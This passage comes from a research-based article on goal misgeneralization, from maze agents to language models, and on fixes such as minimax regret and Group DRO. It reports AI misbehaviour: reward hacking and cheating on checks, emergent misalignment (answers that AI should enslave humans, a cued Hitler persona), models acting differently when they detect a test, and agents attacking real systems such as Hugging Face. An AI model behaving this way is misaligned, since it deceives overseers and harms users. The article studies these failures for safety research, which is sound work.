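Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test. It compares how probable an agent's path would be if the agent were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if the agent were a "device" that responds in a fixed way to what is in front of it. On a 20 × 20 grid, the test gave a path that led efficiently to the goal's old location a probability above 0.999 of being goal-directed. It gave a path that wandered at random until it hit a memorised route a probability of 0.07. The test can therefore separate clear cases,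 but the researchers constructed these paths rather than taking them from trained agents. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

A description of the cue an agent follows can also fit one test well and still be wrong. The agent that chose the yellow gem over the red line seemed to follow colour more than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment in 5 × 5 mazes, training more than 1,000 agents. Most of their first 100 agents also preferred the yellow gem to the red line. But when the line was green instead of red, many of the same agents preferred the line.

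The explanation seems to be that the agents receive images as three separate grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is bright in both the red and green grids, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either. A green line looks just like the yellow line from training in the green grid, but is dark in the red grid. Which grid an agent relied on was arbitrary and could change with the random seed. In a version with black backgrounds, agents' choices between a green line and a red one explained 56% of the variation in their choices between the yellow gem and the red line, so something else was probably also involved.

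Of 512 agents trained with different random seeds to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Someone who tested only a handful of these agents would probably have missed it.

These results challenge imprecise claims about agents' goals more than the idea that agents have goals. The trained agents took about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random, so they were clearly heading for something. The mistake was to describe the cue using concepts that come naturally to people. Gigerenzer's criticism of vague heuristics also applies to claims about goals.

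It is easier to tell what an agent has learned if its rule is readable. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, trained an agent whose policy is a decision tree in a grid world with a goal and lava. The tree showed that the agent had not learned the general task, and the agent got stuck when the goal or the lava moved. Marton presents this as a way to detect goal misgeneralization. By Shah and colleagues' definition, however, an agent that gets stuck has lost its competence, so this failure would not count as goal misgeneralization.

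### Is the reward to blame?

Some apparent cases of goal misgeneralization may instead be due to a misspecified reward. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two by using the training reward to score the agent's behaviour in the new setting. The unwanted behaviour scores well if the reward was misspecified and badly if the agent has misgeneralized.

CoinRun passes this test. The agent is rewarded for reaching the coin wherever it is, so an agent that runs past it earns nothing. The keys-and-chests environment also passes, because surplus keys earn nothing and collecting them delays the reward from the remaining chests.

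The yellow line is a weaker case. The test mazes had no yellow line, so the training reward did not determine whether the gem or the red line was correct. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines. Unless the designers specified more about what they wanted, choosing the gem is a reasonable guess about an ambiguous instruction.

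The CoinRun designers were also at fault, because they chose training levels in which the coin never moved. But the reward was already correct, so rewriting it would achieve nothing, while moving the coin in a few levels solves most of the problem. The test is harder to apply when the reward comes from human ratings, as it did for InstructGPT.

### Predicting preferences from training history

If two goals earn equal reward in training, something else has to determine which one the agent pursues. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Jason Brown and Edward Young tried to predict the outcome from the agent's training history.

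The 298 agents were trained to find an object in 8 × 8 mazes, with a new maze in every episode. Each object was a cross, diamond, plus or ring in black, red or blue. Some agents had one stage of training with a single goal, such as a red cross. Others had a second stage, usually with a different goal. Some mazes also contained a distractor, an object that earned no reward.

For the test, Brown and Young put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, if it reached either. They added a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 possible objects and 276 pairs, and ran 100 episodes with each pair.

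The agents could have behaved erratically, since training had never required them to rank objects. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, with

P(agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

They fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties. This means the agents' preferences were fairly consistent, but it does not show that anyone could have predicted them from the training.

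Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour did. Crosses had the most influence, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the least. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Colour and shape both predicted reward perfectly in each case, so validity cannot explain the difference. The likely explanation is that a cross is more available to this kind of network than a diamond.

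Preferences from the first stage also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross of another colour still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither brought any reward in the second stage.

When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". A rat that has learned that a tone predicts food will learn little about a light later paired with the tone, because the tone already predicts the food.

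### Training as projection

Brown and Young's model, which they call latent policy gradients, reproduces these effects with a small set of weights. If φ is a list of ones and zeros that says which features an object has, the object's value to the agent is

v = φ · Sw

Here w contains the weights, which change during training. S is a fixed saliency matrix that determines how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects the others.

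The model simulates each stage of training as follows:

1. The agent reaches the goal with probability p = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ), and otherwise reaches nothing.
2. Training increases J = p + τh(p), where h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is a measure of randomness. The larger τ is, the less reliably the simulated agent ends up pursuing its goal.
3. The derivative of J with respect to p is 1 + τ ln((1 − p)/p), which equals 1 − τv. The derivative of p with respect to v is p(1 − p), and that of v with respect to w is Sᵀφ.
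4. Multiplying these gives the direction of change, (1 − τv) p(1 − p) Sᵀφ. The weights therefore move only along Sᵀφ, and they stop when v = 1/τ, which is the goal's target value.

The weights at the end of a stage are then

w(new) = w(old) + [(1/τ − φ · Sw(old)) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

Many combinations of weights would give the goal its target value, and training moves the old weights to the nearest such combination, which is a projection. Preferences from earlier training persist because nothing in the new stage trains against them.

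As an idealised example, suppose there are three features (red, cross and blue), the weights start at zero, and the target value is 4. Suppose also that S is the identity matrix, so all features are equally salient and none spills over into the others. The update then subtracts the goal's current value from 4 and divides the result equally between the goal's two features.

| | Red | Cross | Blue | Value of a red cross | Value of a blue cross |
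|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on a red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| After further training on a blue cross | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

When the second stage begins, the blue cross already has a value of 2, because it is a cross. Training has to add only 2 more, so cross and blue gain 1 each. The gain for cross also raises the value of the red cross to 5. The model therefore predicts that the agent will still choose the red cross over the blue one about 73% of the time, even though its most recent training was entirely on the blue cross.

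The example also shows blocking, since blue ends with a weight of 1 but would have reached 2 if the agent had trained on the blue cross alone. Training in the opposite order reverses the preference. If the second goal had been a blue ring, which shares no feature with a red cross, both goals would have ended with a value of 4 and the order would not have mattered. Brown and Young likewise found strong order effects only between goals that shared a feature.

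Real agents had weaker preferences than this. The best-fitting value of τ was 0.698, which gives a target value of about 1.43 instead of 4. With that target and the fitted saliencies, the same calculation, still starting from zero, predicts that the agent chooses the red cross about 58% of the time. The fitted saliencies also explain the difference between crosses and diamonds. After training, about two thirds of a red cross's value comes from being a cross, while a little over half of a red diamond's value comes from being red.

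### How much does the order of training matter?

Brown and Young compared their model with one that ignores the order of the stages and one that uses only the last stage. The table shows how often each model predicted which object the agent preferred from the training history alone, again leaving out near-ties. The last column also leaves out episodes where the agent reached neither object.

| Model | All outcomes | Only the choice between the two objects |
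|---|---|---|
| Full model | 87.7% | 79.0% |
| Ignores the order of stages | 87.1% | 78.6% |
| Uses only the last stage | 77.3% | 71.7% |

Taking the first stage into account improved the predictions by 7 to 10 percentage points, which is good evidence that earlier training matters. Knowing which stage came first added less than one point. In the illustration, a model that ignored order would predict a tie between the red cross and the blue cross, so the prediction of 5 against 4 depends entirely on order, which improved the predictions least.

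The order of training stages made more difference in a harder comparison, where Brown and Young fitted the models only to agents with one stage of training and then predicted the preferences of agents with two. They measured the mismatch between predicted and observed choices, with 0 being a perfect match. Uniform guessing scored 0.378, the full model 0.185, the model that ignores order 0.202, and the model that uses only the last stage 0.264.

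These results all come from one kind of network, one learning algorithm, one type of maze and at most two stages of training. Brown and Young also trained each agent only once. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results make that a serious limitation, because an agent might have developed different preferences with a different random seed. Averages over many agents are less affected, so the model is more credible as an account of what a training history tends to produce than as a prediction about a single agent.

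The model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, so it cannot represent an agent that wants crosses only if they are red. When Brown and Young added values for pairs of features to a version without spillover between features, the mismatch fell from 0.177 to 0.161, so the agents' preferences were probably not purely additive.

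## Predicting goal misgeneralization in capable language models

The maze agents could tell objects apart only by colour and shape, so researchers could list almost every goal an agent might learn to pursue. That list is much longer for a large language model. During pretraining, before its designers reward it for anything, the model learns to predict text about most areas of human life and picks up concepts such as honesty, fraud and what an examiner wants to hear. These concepts could make the intended goal easier to learn, but they also give the model more goals that would earn the same reward.

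### Why capability might raise the risk

Suppose the company rewards its payment agent whenever the agent's decision matches a human auditor's verdict, and the auditor is wrong about 5% of the training requests. An agent that judged every request correctly would be rewarded 95% of the time, while one that predicted the auditor's verdicts, including the mistaken ones, would be rewarded every time. "What the auditor will approve" is therefore a more valid cue to reward than "whether the request is genuine", by a margin equal to the auditor's error rate.

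A weak agent gains nothing from this difference, because it can't tell where the auditor will go wrong. Suppose an agent foresees a share k of the auditor's mistakes and copies them, and judges every other request correctly. It earns the reward in a share

0.95 + 0.05k

of cases. A more capable agent will probably have a higher k, so it has more to gain from the wrong goal.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a 2025 essay by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, makes the general argument. Training strengthens the computations inside a model that lead to highly rewarded behaviour. If going against the designers' intentions sometimes earns more, the intended goal cannot earn the maximum. The essay describes three kinds of motivation that can:

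- A fitness-seeker pursues reward itself, or something close to it, such as getting deployed.
- A schemer has some other long-term aim, and earns reward in training because it must get deployed before it can pursue that aim.
- A kludge is a collection of narrow drives, such as passing test cases when programming and pleasing a rating model in conversation, which together earn full reward.

A fitness-seeker, a schemer or a kludge could behave perfectly in training. Mallen and Shlegeris think that in deployment a fitness-seeker would probably keep doing what would score well, while a schemer would try to gain power. What a kludge does depends on its parts. They also think varied training makes kludges less likely, because when a model has no ready-made drive for a task but can work out what would score well, training strengthens the general habit of working that out.

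Agents' observed behavior fits fitness-seekers and kludges better than schemers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived or overreached to finish the task or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power. This is only weak evidence against scheming, since a competent schemer would wait for a good opportunity.

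### Why it might lower the risk

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that a language model must learn very early what people mean by helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. It could understand these concepts without acting on them, but Carlsmith thinks their early presence makes them more likely to shape its motivations. Pretraining thus makes the intended goal highly available to a language model, whereas a CoinRun agent starts without any concept of a coin.

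But pretraining also makes the auditor's opinion easy to represent, since people write a lot about pleasing teachers, bosses and judges. Carlsmith's point is reassuring only if pretraining helps a model learn honesty more than it helps it learn to please the auditor.

Broad training is the other reason for optimism, because a language model trained on thousands of kinds of task will encounter many cases in which a crude proxy fails. A few such exceptions in training were enough to help the CoinRun agents. If honest suppliers sometimes write from new addresses in training, and fraudsters from familiar ones, a payment agent is unlikely to learn "a familiar address" as its goal.

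But the auditor scores those cases too. An agent that predicts the auditor's verdict earns the reward whatever the verdict is, so adding these cases never penalizes the goal "what the auditor will approve". The designers can separate that goal from the intended one only by using cases where they know the auditor is wrong and reward the correct answer anyway.

Mallen and Shlegeris describe another way to tell apart models with different goals, which they call an honest test. Developers credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A model that pursues reward accepts, while a model with the intended goal refuses. A model that is trying to get deployed also refuses, because accepting would reveal that it doesn't have the intended goal.

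Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect dangerously capable models to maximise reward. They think many current models finish training without learning certain kinds of cheating that would have scored well, because the models never tried them. They compare training to Bayesian inference, in which the model's earlier inclinations are the prior and reward is the evidence. Many long-term aims would each produce a schemer, which shifts the prior towards schemers if all aims are about equally likely. But reasoning about a long-term aim takes time, which shifts the prior towards fitness-seekers and kludges.

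The two cases are therefore compatible as accounts of training. They differ on how long the intended goal's early advantage can last when the reward slightly favours something else.

### How long a head start lasts

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse a simple model that can put numbers on this. They treat a language model as a mixture of fixed policies, where policy i produces a share wᵢ of the answers. Each policy has a score ηᵢ, and its share is

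wᵢ = exp(ηᵢ) / (exp(η₁) + exp(η₂) + …)

Training adjusts the scores to raise the average reward r̄. If policy i earns rᵢ on average, its score changes at the rate

dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

A policy that earns more reward than average becomes more common, and it does so faster if the model already uses it often. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that every policy earning less than the maximum reward eventually fades out, and that if two policies both earn the maximum, the more common one keeps increasing its lead.

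Suppose a model initially follows the intended policy in 60% of cases, a rival policy that earns the same reward in 20%, and a policy that earns nothing in the remaining 20%. By the time training has reduced the unrewarded policy to 1%, the ratio of the intended policy to its rival has grown from 3:1 to about 10:1. Training therefore enlarges whatever lead pretraining gave one of two equally rewarded goals, which helps the designers only if the intended goal started ahead.

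The auditor's mistakes favor a policy that predicts the auditor over one that judges requests correctly. If the first policy predicts the auditor perfectly and produces a share w of all answers, with the second producing the rest, the log-odds of w grow at the rate 2e × w(1 − w), where e is the auditor's error rate. The table gives the training time, in arbitrary units, before the first policy produces half of all answers.

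| Starting share of the auditor-predicting policy | Auditor wrong 5% of the time | Auditor wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 133 | 664 |
| 1% | 1,082 | 5,409 |
| 0.1% | 10,128 | 50,640 |

The auditor-predicting policy always becomes dominant eventually. Making other policies more common at the start only delays this, though the delay may be longer than any developer would train. The policy takes eight or nine times as long to become dominant if it starts out ten times rarer, and five times as long if the auditor is five times more accurate. These figures assume that training only changes how often the model uses each policy, but real training also changes the policies themselves and can produce new ones.

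To demonstrate this kind of selection in a real model, Barzdukas and colleagues taught Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, to answer as one of two characters. "Alice" answered multiple-choice questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the reverse. The researchers then rewarded correct answers, using only questions labelled A, and the model came to answer almost always as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on questions labelled B. The model could still have answered the B questions, since they differed from the A questions only in their label. The experiment shows that such failures can happen, but it doesn't measure how often they do, because the researchers built both characters into the model.

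### What models learn from narrow training

For most models, nobody knows beforehand which policies or traits training could bring out. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the answers contained security flaws but didn't mention them. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to selected questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some answers gave illegal advice or asserted that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. Betley and colleagues call this effect of fine-tuning emergent misalignment. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and almost zero for weaker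 models.

Several traits fit the training data, including "writes insecure code", "harms users without telling them" and "is malicious". In a control experiment, the users in the training data asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. The answers contained the same code, but the model did not become broadly misaligned in the standard test, which suggests that apparent intent matters.

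The researchers did not expect the result and write that it surprised even people in the field. A forecaster might have listed "is malicious" as a possible trait but would have had little basis for predicting 20% rather than 1%.

The insecure-code models usually still refused harmful requests, and models trained to comply with such requests did not show the same broad misalignment. This is evidence against the explanation that fine-tuning merely removed the model's safety training. A version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that had only been through pretraining also became misaligned, so a peculiarity of safety training cannot be the whole explanation either. Other researchers have found an internal feature linked to toxic characters, which this kind of fine-tuning strengthens. That supports the "malicious character" explanation but doesn't let us predict which tasks will strengthen the feature.

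Betley and colleagues distinguish emergent misalignment from goal misgeneralization because the harmful answers are diffuse and don't serve a goal. Emergent misalignment also doesn't meet Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization, because the training examples were themselves bad. It is still relevant to forecasting because it shows that a model can learn a much broader trait than its task requires.

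Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, showed that such a trait can depend on a cue. They fine-tuned models on recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient if the dish was fish and were harmless otherwise, so fish was a cue to harm with a validity of 1. The models seemed harmless when answering general questions, but sometimes gave misaligned answers when the same questions mentioned fish or the sea. Other training data produced similar results:

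| Harmful part of the training data | Model | Cue in the question or instructions | Misaligned without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonous fish recipes (20% of the data) | GPT-4o | a "fishing trip" instead of a "road trip" | 0% | 8.7% |
| Insecure code (20%) | GPT-4o | answer as a Python string | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code (20%) | GPT-4.1 | answer as a Python string | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
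| Insecure code for teaching (100%) | GPT-4.1 | the answer is for a class | near 0% | 7.1% |

The last row shows that the "teaching" models were misaligned when the question resembled their training, which qualifies the earlier control experiment. GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code showed near-zero misalignment with the same wording, so the wording alone doesn't explain the result.

A forecaster who knew the recipe data could have predicted the cue and the direction of the effect, but its size would have been much harder to predict. A question about a seafood dinner party produced misaligned answers only 1.4% of the time, and on some questions the insecure-code models were most misaligned at an intermediate share of insecure code.

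A persona can depend on a cue in the same way. In earlier work on "weird generalization", Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions with answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as his favourite composer. All 90 questions asked for the answer in an unusual format. The trained model normally still called itself ChatGPT, but it took on the Hitler persona when a question asked for that format. In Dubiński and colleagues' version, models asked to use the format called themselves Hitler 31% of the time and gave misaligned answers to general questions 11% of the time.

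The format was easy to identify as a cue because it separated the 90 examples from the rest. The persona was harder to foresee, since someone checking the answers one by one might find nothing wrong with them. It is also unclear whether the model adopted new values or only recognised whose biography the answers described and started to play the part.

Cheating in training may also lead to broader misalignment. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models became misaligned on unrelated tests after learning to cheat on programming tasks. In those tasks, the cue to reward was passing the automatic checks, which the models could do without solving the problem. At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce this with four open-weight models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026).

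In one version, the instructions described the cheats and asked the models not to use them, but all four models still learned to cheat in most runs. In another version, the models first trained on about 70,000 invented documents that described the cheats, and only the two Olmo models went on to cheat. Their average scores across several tests of misalignment were between 5.7% and 12.8%. Two runs of the smaller Olmo model that differed only in random seed scored 65% and 39% on a test of willingness to frame a colleague.

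Learning to cheat was therefore fairly predictable, but the misalignment that followed was not. Some of it may not have come from cheating. Two of the models became more misaligned after training on the documents alone. MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen this in their models. The smaller Olmo model also drifted slightly towards misalignment when the researchers trained it on tasks that offered no way to cheat.

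### A forecasting procedure

Someone who wants to predict what a model will pursue can use the same quantities as for a cue:

1. List the candidate goals. Include the intended goal, any feature that usually accompanies reward, whatever the grader actually scores, and conditional goals such as "be careful if this looks like a test".
2. Estimate each goal's validity under the actual reward, including the grader's mistakes. This is the share of training cases in which the model would earn the reward by pursuing the goal as well as it can.
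3. Judge each goal's availability. One measure is how often the model already acts on the goal before reward training. If it never does, there is nothing for the reward to strengthen.
4. Find the cases in which the goals diverge, and estimate how common they will be in deployment.
5. Before testing, write down a probability for each goal and what each one predicts.

An AI agent's motive is easy to misjudge. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that their main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation scored them, not stealing the answers. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected them to be after the answers (*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, 2026).

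The fourth step may turn up only unusual cases. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to predict whether code is correct. Its possible goals produce the same behaviour on the training data but different behaviour on adversarial code. A test that sampled only ordinary code would not distinguish them.

The fifth step calls for a separate prediction for each goal because an average can be misleading. Suppose a forecaster considers two goals equally likely, and a model would cause harm in every conflict case under one goal and in none under the other. "Harm in 50% of conflict cases" is then a poor forecast, because neither goal would produce that rate.

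### The procedure applied to multiple-choice questions

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (August 2026) turned 1,266 maths problems into four-option questions and rewarded language models for choosing the right answer. For some models, the right answer was always option A. As in CoinRun, the rewards were all correct but didn't distinguish the intended goal from a simpler one.

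Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, reached an accuracy of about 67% when trained with the answers shuffled. If the correct answer is always A in training, trying to solve the problems would therefore earn the reward about two thirds of the time, while choosing A would earn it every time. If the model solved the problems it could and chose A on the rest, it would also earn full reward. Assuming it guesses at random when it can't solve a problem, an accuracy of 67% means that it solves about 56% of all problems.

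| Candidate goal | Rewarded in training | Chooses A when answers are shuffled | Accuracy when answers are shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 67% | about 25% | 67% |
| Solve it if possible, otherwise choose A | 100% | 58% | 67% |
| Choose A | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| *Observed after training with A always right* | | *99%* | *26%* |

Validity favours the two goals that involve choosing A, and availability favours always choosing A, because that requires no mathematics. The first stage of training probably strengthened this advantage, because the models had to answer with only a letter and couldn't write out any working. A forecaster should therefore have put most of the probability on "choose A", and the result closely matches that forecast.

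The same reasoning suggests that better models should be less vulnerable to the shortcut, since they get nearly as much reward from solving the problems as from choosing A. The training method, GRPO, also reinforces only answers that score better than the model's other answers to the same question. If a model solves a problem every time, its answers all score the same and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. The larger Qwen2.5 models did keep high accuracy and rarely adopted the shortcut.

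But Llama 3.1-8B would have contradicted this forecast. It reached 82% accuracy when trained with shuffled answers, but when A was always right in training, it chose A on 94% of the test questions and its accuracy fell to 31%. These numbers fit a model that ignores the problem and picks A about 92% of the time and otherwise answers as usual. Such a model would be right on about 30% of all questions. The procedure predicted the rival goal well, but it did not predict which of the more capable models would adopt it.

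Some of the models could still do the mathematics. Another language model judged that in 66% of test cases, Qwen2.5-3B chose a wrong option even though its written reasoning supported the right answer. An automatic check of the last number in the reasoning put the figure at 19%. The estimates differ widely, but after training with shuffled answers they were only 6% and zero. This pattern looks more like goal misgeneralization than a loss of competence.

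The forecast also needs to specify where the goal applies, because "choose A in maths questions" and "choose A in any multiple-choice question" earn the same reward in training. On 50 questions from other subjects, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time, compared with 27% after ordinary training. Mishra and colleagues also gave it a choice between a harmful action and honest work. It chose the harmful action 84% of the time when that action was option A, and never when it was option B. Someone who saw only the first ordering could have concluded that the model had acquired bad values.

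Applying the procedure to a known result makes the procedure look more accurate than it is, because hindsight helps in choosing the candidates. Only predictions made beforehand, across many models, could show how accurate it is.

### When signs of testing act as a cue

All these forecasts need to be tested, but a capable model may detect that it is being tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

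A model can learn to use signs of testing as a cue because only graded behaviour is rewarded. If the payment agent's training requests all come from invented companies, the goal "be careful when the company looks invented" gets as much reward as "be careful". The two goals diverge when the agent starts working for a real company, where only the second still requires care.

Barzdukas and colleagues built a model in which the date acted as such a cue. Reward training on tasks from 2025 improved its results on those tasks but left it underperforming on tasks from 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 tasks fixed the underperformance on those tasks but not on tasks from 2027. A developer who kept testing on last year's tasks would have seen steady improvement.

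Suppose a model misbehaves at rate b when it takes a case to be real, and never when it takes the case to be a test. It recognises a share t of tests and mistakes a share f of real cases for tests. Then

rate in testing = b(1 − t)

rate in deployment = b(1 − f)

With t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the model misbehaves nine times as often in deployment as in testing. If it passes all 300 tests, the developer can be 95% confident that its failure rate in testing is below 1%, but its failure rate in deployment could be as high as 9%.

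Tests could also overstate the danger if a model does something harmful because it concludes that nothing is real. Anthropic investigated incidents from 2026 in which Claude models attacked real computer systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but by mistake they did. In the most serious case, the model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence to the contrary.

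That statement could have explained the model's behaviour, so Anthropic ran what amounts to a conflict-case test, restarting the model partway through with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model acknowledged more possible harm but behaved much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its statements about being in a simulation were therefore a poor guide to what its actions depended on.

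Anthropic had no warning of misbehaviour this severe from its pre-release tests. In a simulated replication, newer models took harmful actions less often, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is cautious about generalising from this result because it does not show what the models would do if they believed the systems were real.

A developer can measure how much a model relies on signs of testing by varying those signs while keeping the task the same, as with any other cue. But the developer must know what the signs are. Dubiński and colleagues' fish models passed the standard test because none of its questions mentioned the sea, and a model could recognise a test by something equally unexpected.

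### How far the results from toy agents carry over

The same basic failure occurs in language models. Always choosing A is very close to running to the end of a CoinRun level, and some of the language models stayed competent in much the same way. Chance also affects the outcome in both settings. Dubiński and colleagues trained several models, differing only in random seed, on the persona data with an added instruction that should have suppressed the persona. When later given one similar but harmless instruction, some of these models never called themselves Hitler, while others did so up to 90% of the time.

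The maze agents' tendency to keep pursuing goals from an earlier stage of training makes it plausible that concepts from pretraining survive later reward training. But the evidence is indirect, because each stage of maze training rewards reaching one object, while pretraining rewards only predicting text.

Numerical predictions carry over less well from maze agents to language models. Latent policy gradients could predict a maze agent's preferences because *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* used objects with known features. Nobody had a comparable list of features for GPT-4o before emergent misalignment appeared, and a formula can't assign weight to a trait it omits. The maze agents also couldn't represent a grader or recognise a test, so they provide no evidence about the goals that cause most concern in capable models.

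The language-model experiments only partly fill this gap. Mishra and colleagues' models had at most 14 billion parameters, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are no longer current. The trend with capability also differs between experiments. More capable models were more prone to emergent misalignment, while the larger Qwen2.5 models were less prone to the option-A shortcut. Greater capability could explain both results, because a model that is better at the intended task has less need for a shortcut but may also be better at recognising what kind of character would write its training examples.

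None of these studies tests what happens when a model thinks about its own goals. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the 2025 essay, Mallen calls this the most important omission from the original account. A model that can reflect might notice that two of its goals conflict and settle on one, and its training rewards would not necessarily predict which.

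## What to change when a cue will not hold

Even when nobody can predict which goal a model will learn, its developer can make the wrong one less likely or limit the harm it does. Changing the training cases is the best first step, because training doesn't favor the right cue over the wrong one until it includes cases where the two lead to different answers.

### Add the missing cases to training

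If the address and the purchase order always agreed in the company's records, the company can add requests on which they disagree, such as honest suppliers with a valid order who write from a new address, and frauds from a familiar address with no order. *When Listening Becomes Easier* notes that for robots, too, extra demonstrations reduce shortcut learning only if they add the relevant variation.

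Moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun levels helped a great deal, but the researchers knew that the coin was the thing to move. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied a method that does not require knowing the proxy in advance. It relies on regret:

regret = best achievable reward in a level − the agent's reward in that level

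Ordinary training maximises the agent's average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax regret training adds an adversary that looks for the levels where the agent's regret is greatest, and the agent trains on those. Suppose an agent earns 1 for reaching the cheese in a maze, but it always goes to the corner. If the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of levels, the agent's average regret is only 0.01, and ordinary training may stop before correcting the fault. If an adversary had found those levels, it would choose only them, and the average regret would be 1.

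Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this. Training that stops within ε of the best possible average may produce an agent that pursues the proxy if the two goals diverge in at most a share ε of the levels. An agent within ε of the minimax regret optimum loses at most ε on average, whatever mix of levels it meets later, because a perfect agent has no regret on any level and this agent's regret is therefore at most ε on every level. An adversary that selected levels for low reward instead of high regret could choose mazes with the cheese walled off, which teach the agent nothing.

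The researchers tested this in three maze games, varying the share of conflict levels from 0.001% to 10%. Ordinary training needed about 10% conflict levels to succeed in two games and about 1% in the third. In the game where the cheese was usually in the corner, every regret-based method they tried succeeded with 1% conflict levels. The strongest version, which edits high-regret levels to make similar ones and uses the exact best achievable score, did well in all three games at every share above zero.

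In practice nobody knows the best achievable score, so the usual methods estimate regret from the highest score the agent has ever reached on that level. This failed in a game with keys and chests, where the editing method did worse than ordinary training. An agent that wastes time on surplus keys rarely gets a high score by chance, so its regret looks small. The method also needs a simulator that can produce conflict cases and a reward that is correct in them. If the reward is an auditor's verdict, a payment agent that predicts the auditor perfectly has no regret on any request, so no adversary will expose it.

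### Give rare groups more weight

A company may already have conflict cases but too few to affect the model. Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimization) divides the training cases into groups, usually by the right answer and the shortcut cue together. It then minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss, as *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) explains:

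choose the model that minimises max over groups g of (average loss in g)

For the payment agent with three cues, this changes which rule is best.

| Rule | Accuracy when the address is right | When the address is wrong | Overall in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three cues | 96% | 64% | 92.8% |
| Purchase order only | 80% | 80% | 80.0% |

If Group DRO minimised errors directly, it would select the second rule and give up 12.8 points of training accuracy. That is a lot to lose if only the address becomes less reliable, but it is worthwhile if fraudsters also learn to copy the writing style, or if paying a fraud costs much more than refusing a supplier.

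Deep feature reweighting takes less computation. It keeps the trained network and retrains only its last layer on a set with equal numbers from each group. The smallest group determines the size of that set. If the records contain only 12 frauds from familiar addresses, the balanced set has 48 requests. The method also assumes that the network has learned the core cue but gives it too little weight. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that this assumption has no theoretical justification, and in their XOR task with very rare exceptions, the network hardly learned the core cue.

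Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared both methods with three newer ones on images, using little data and very strong shortcuts. Many of the methods needed group labels, which take a lot of work to write by hand, and an automatic labelling tool worked poorly when the rare groups were very small. The validation data also contained too few rare cases to tune the methods reliably. Some methods avoid group labels during training, but *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) observes that they all still use group information to choose the final model.

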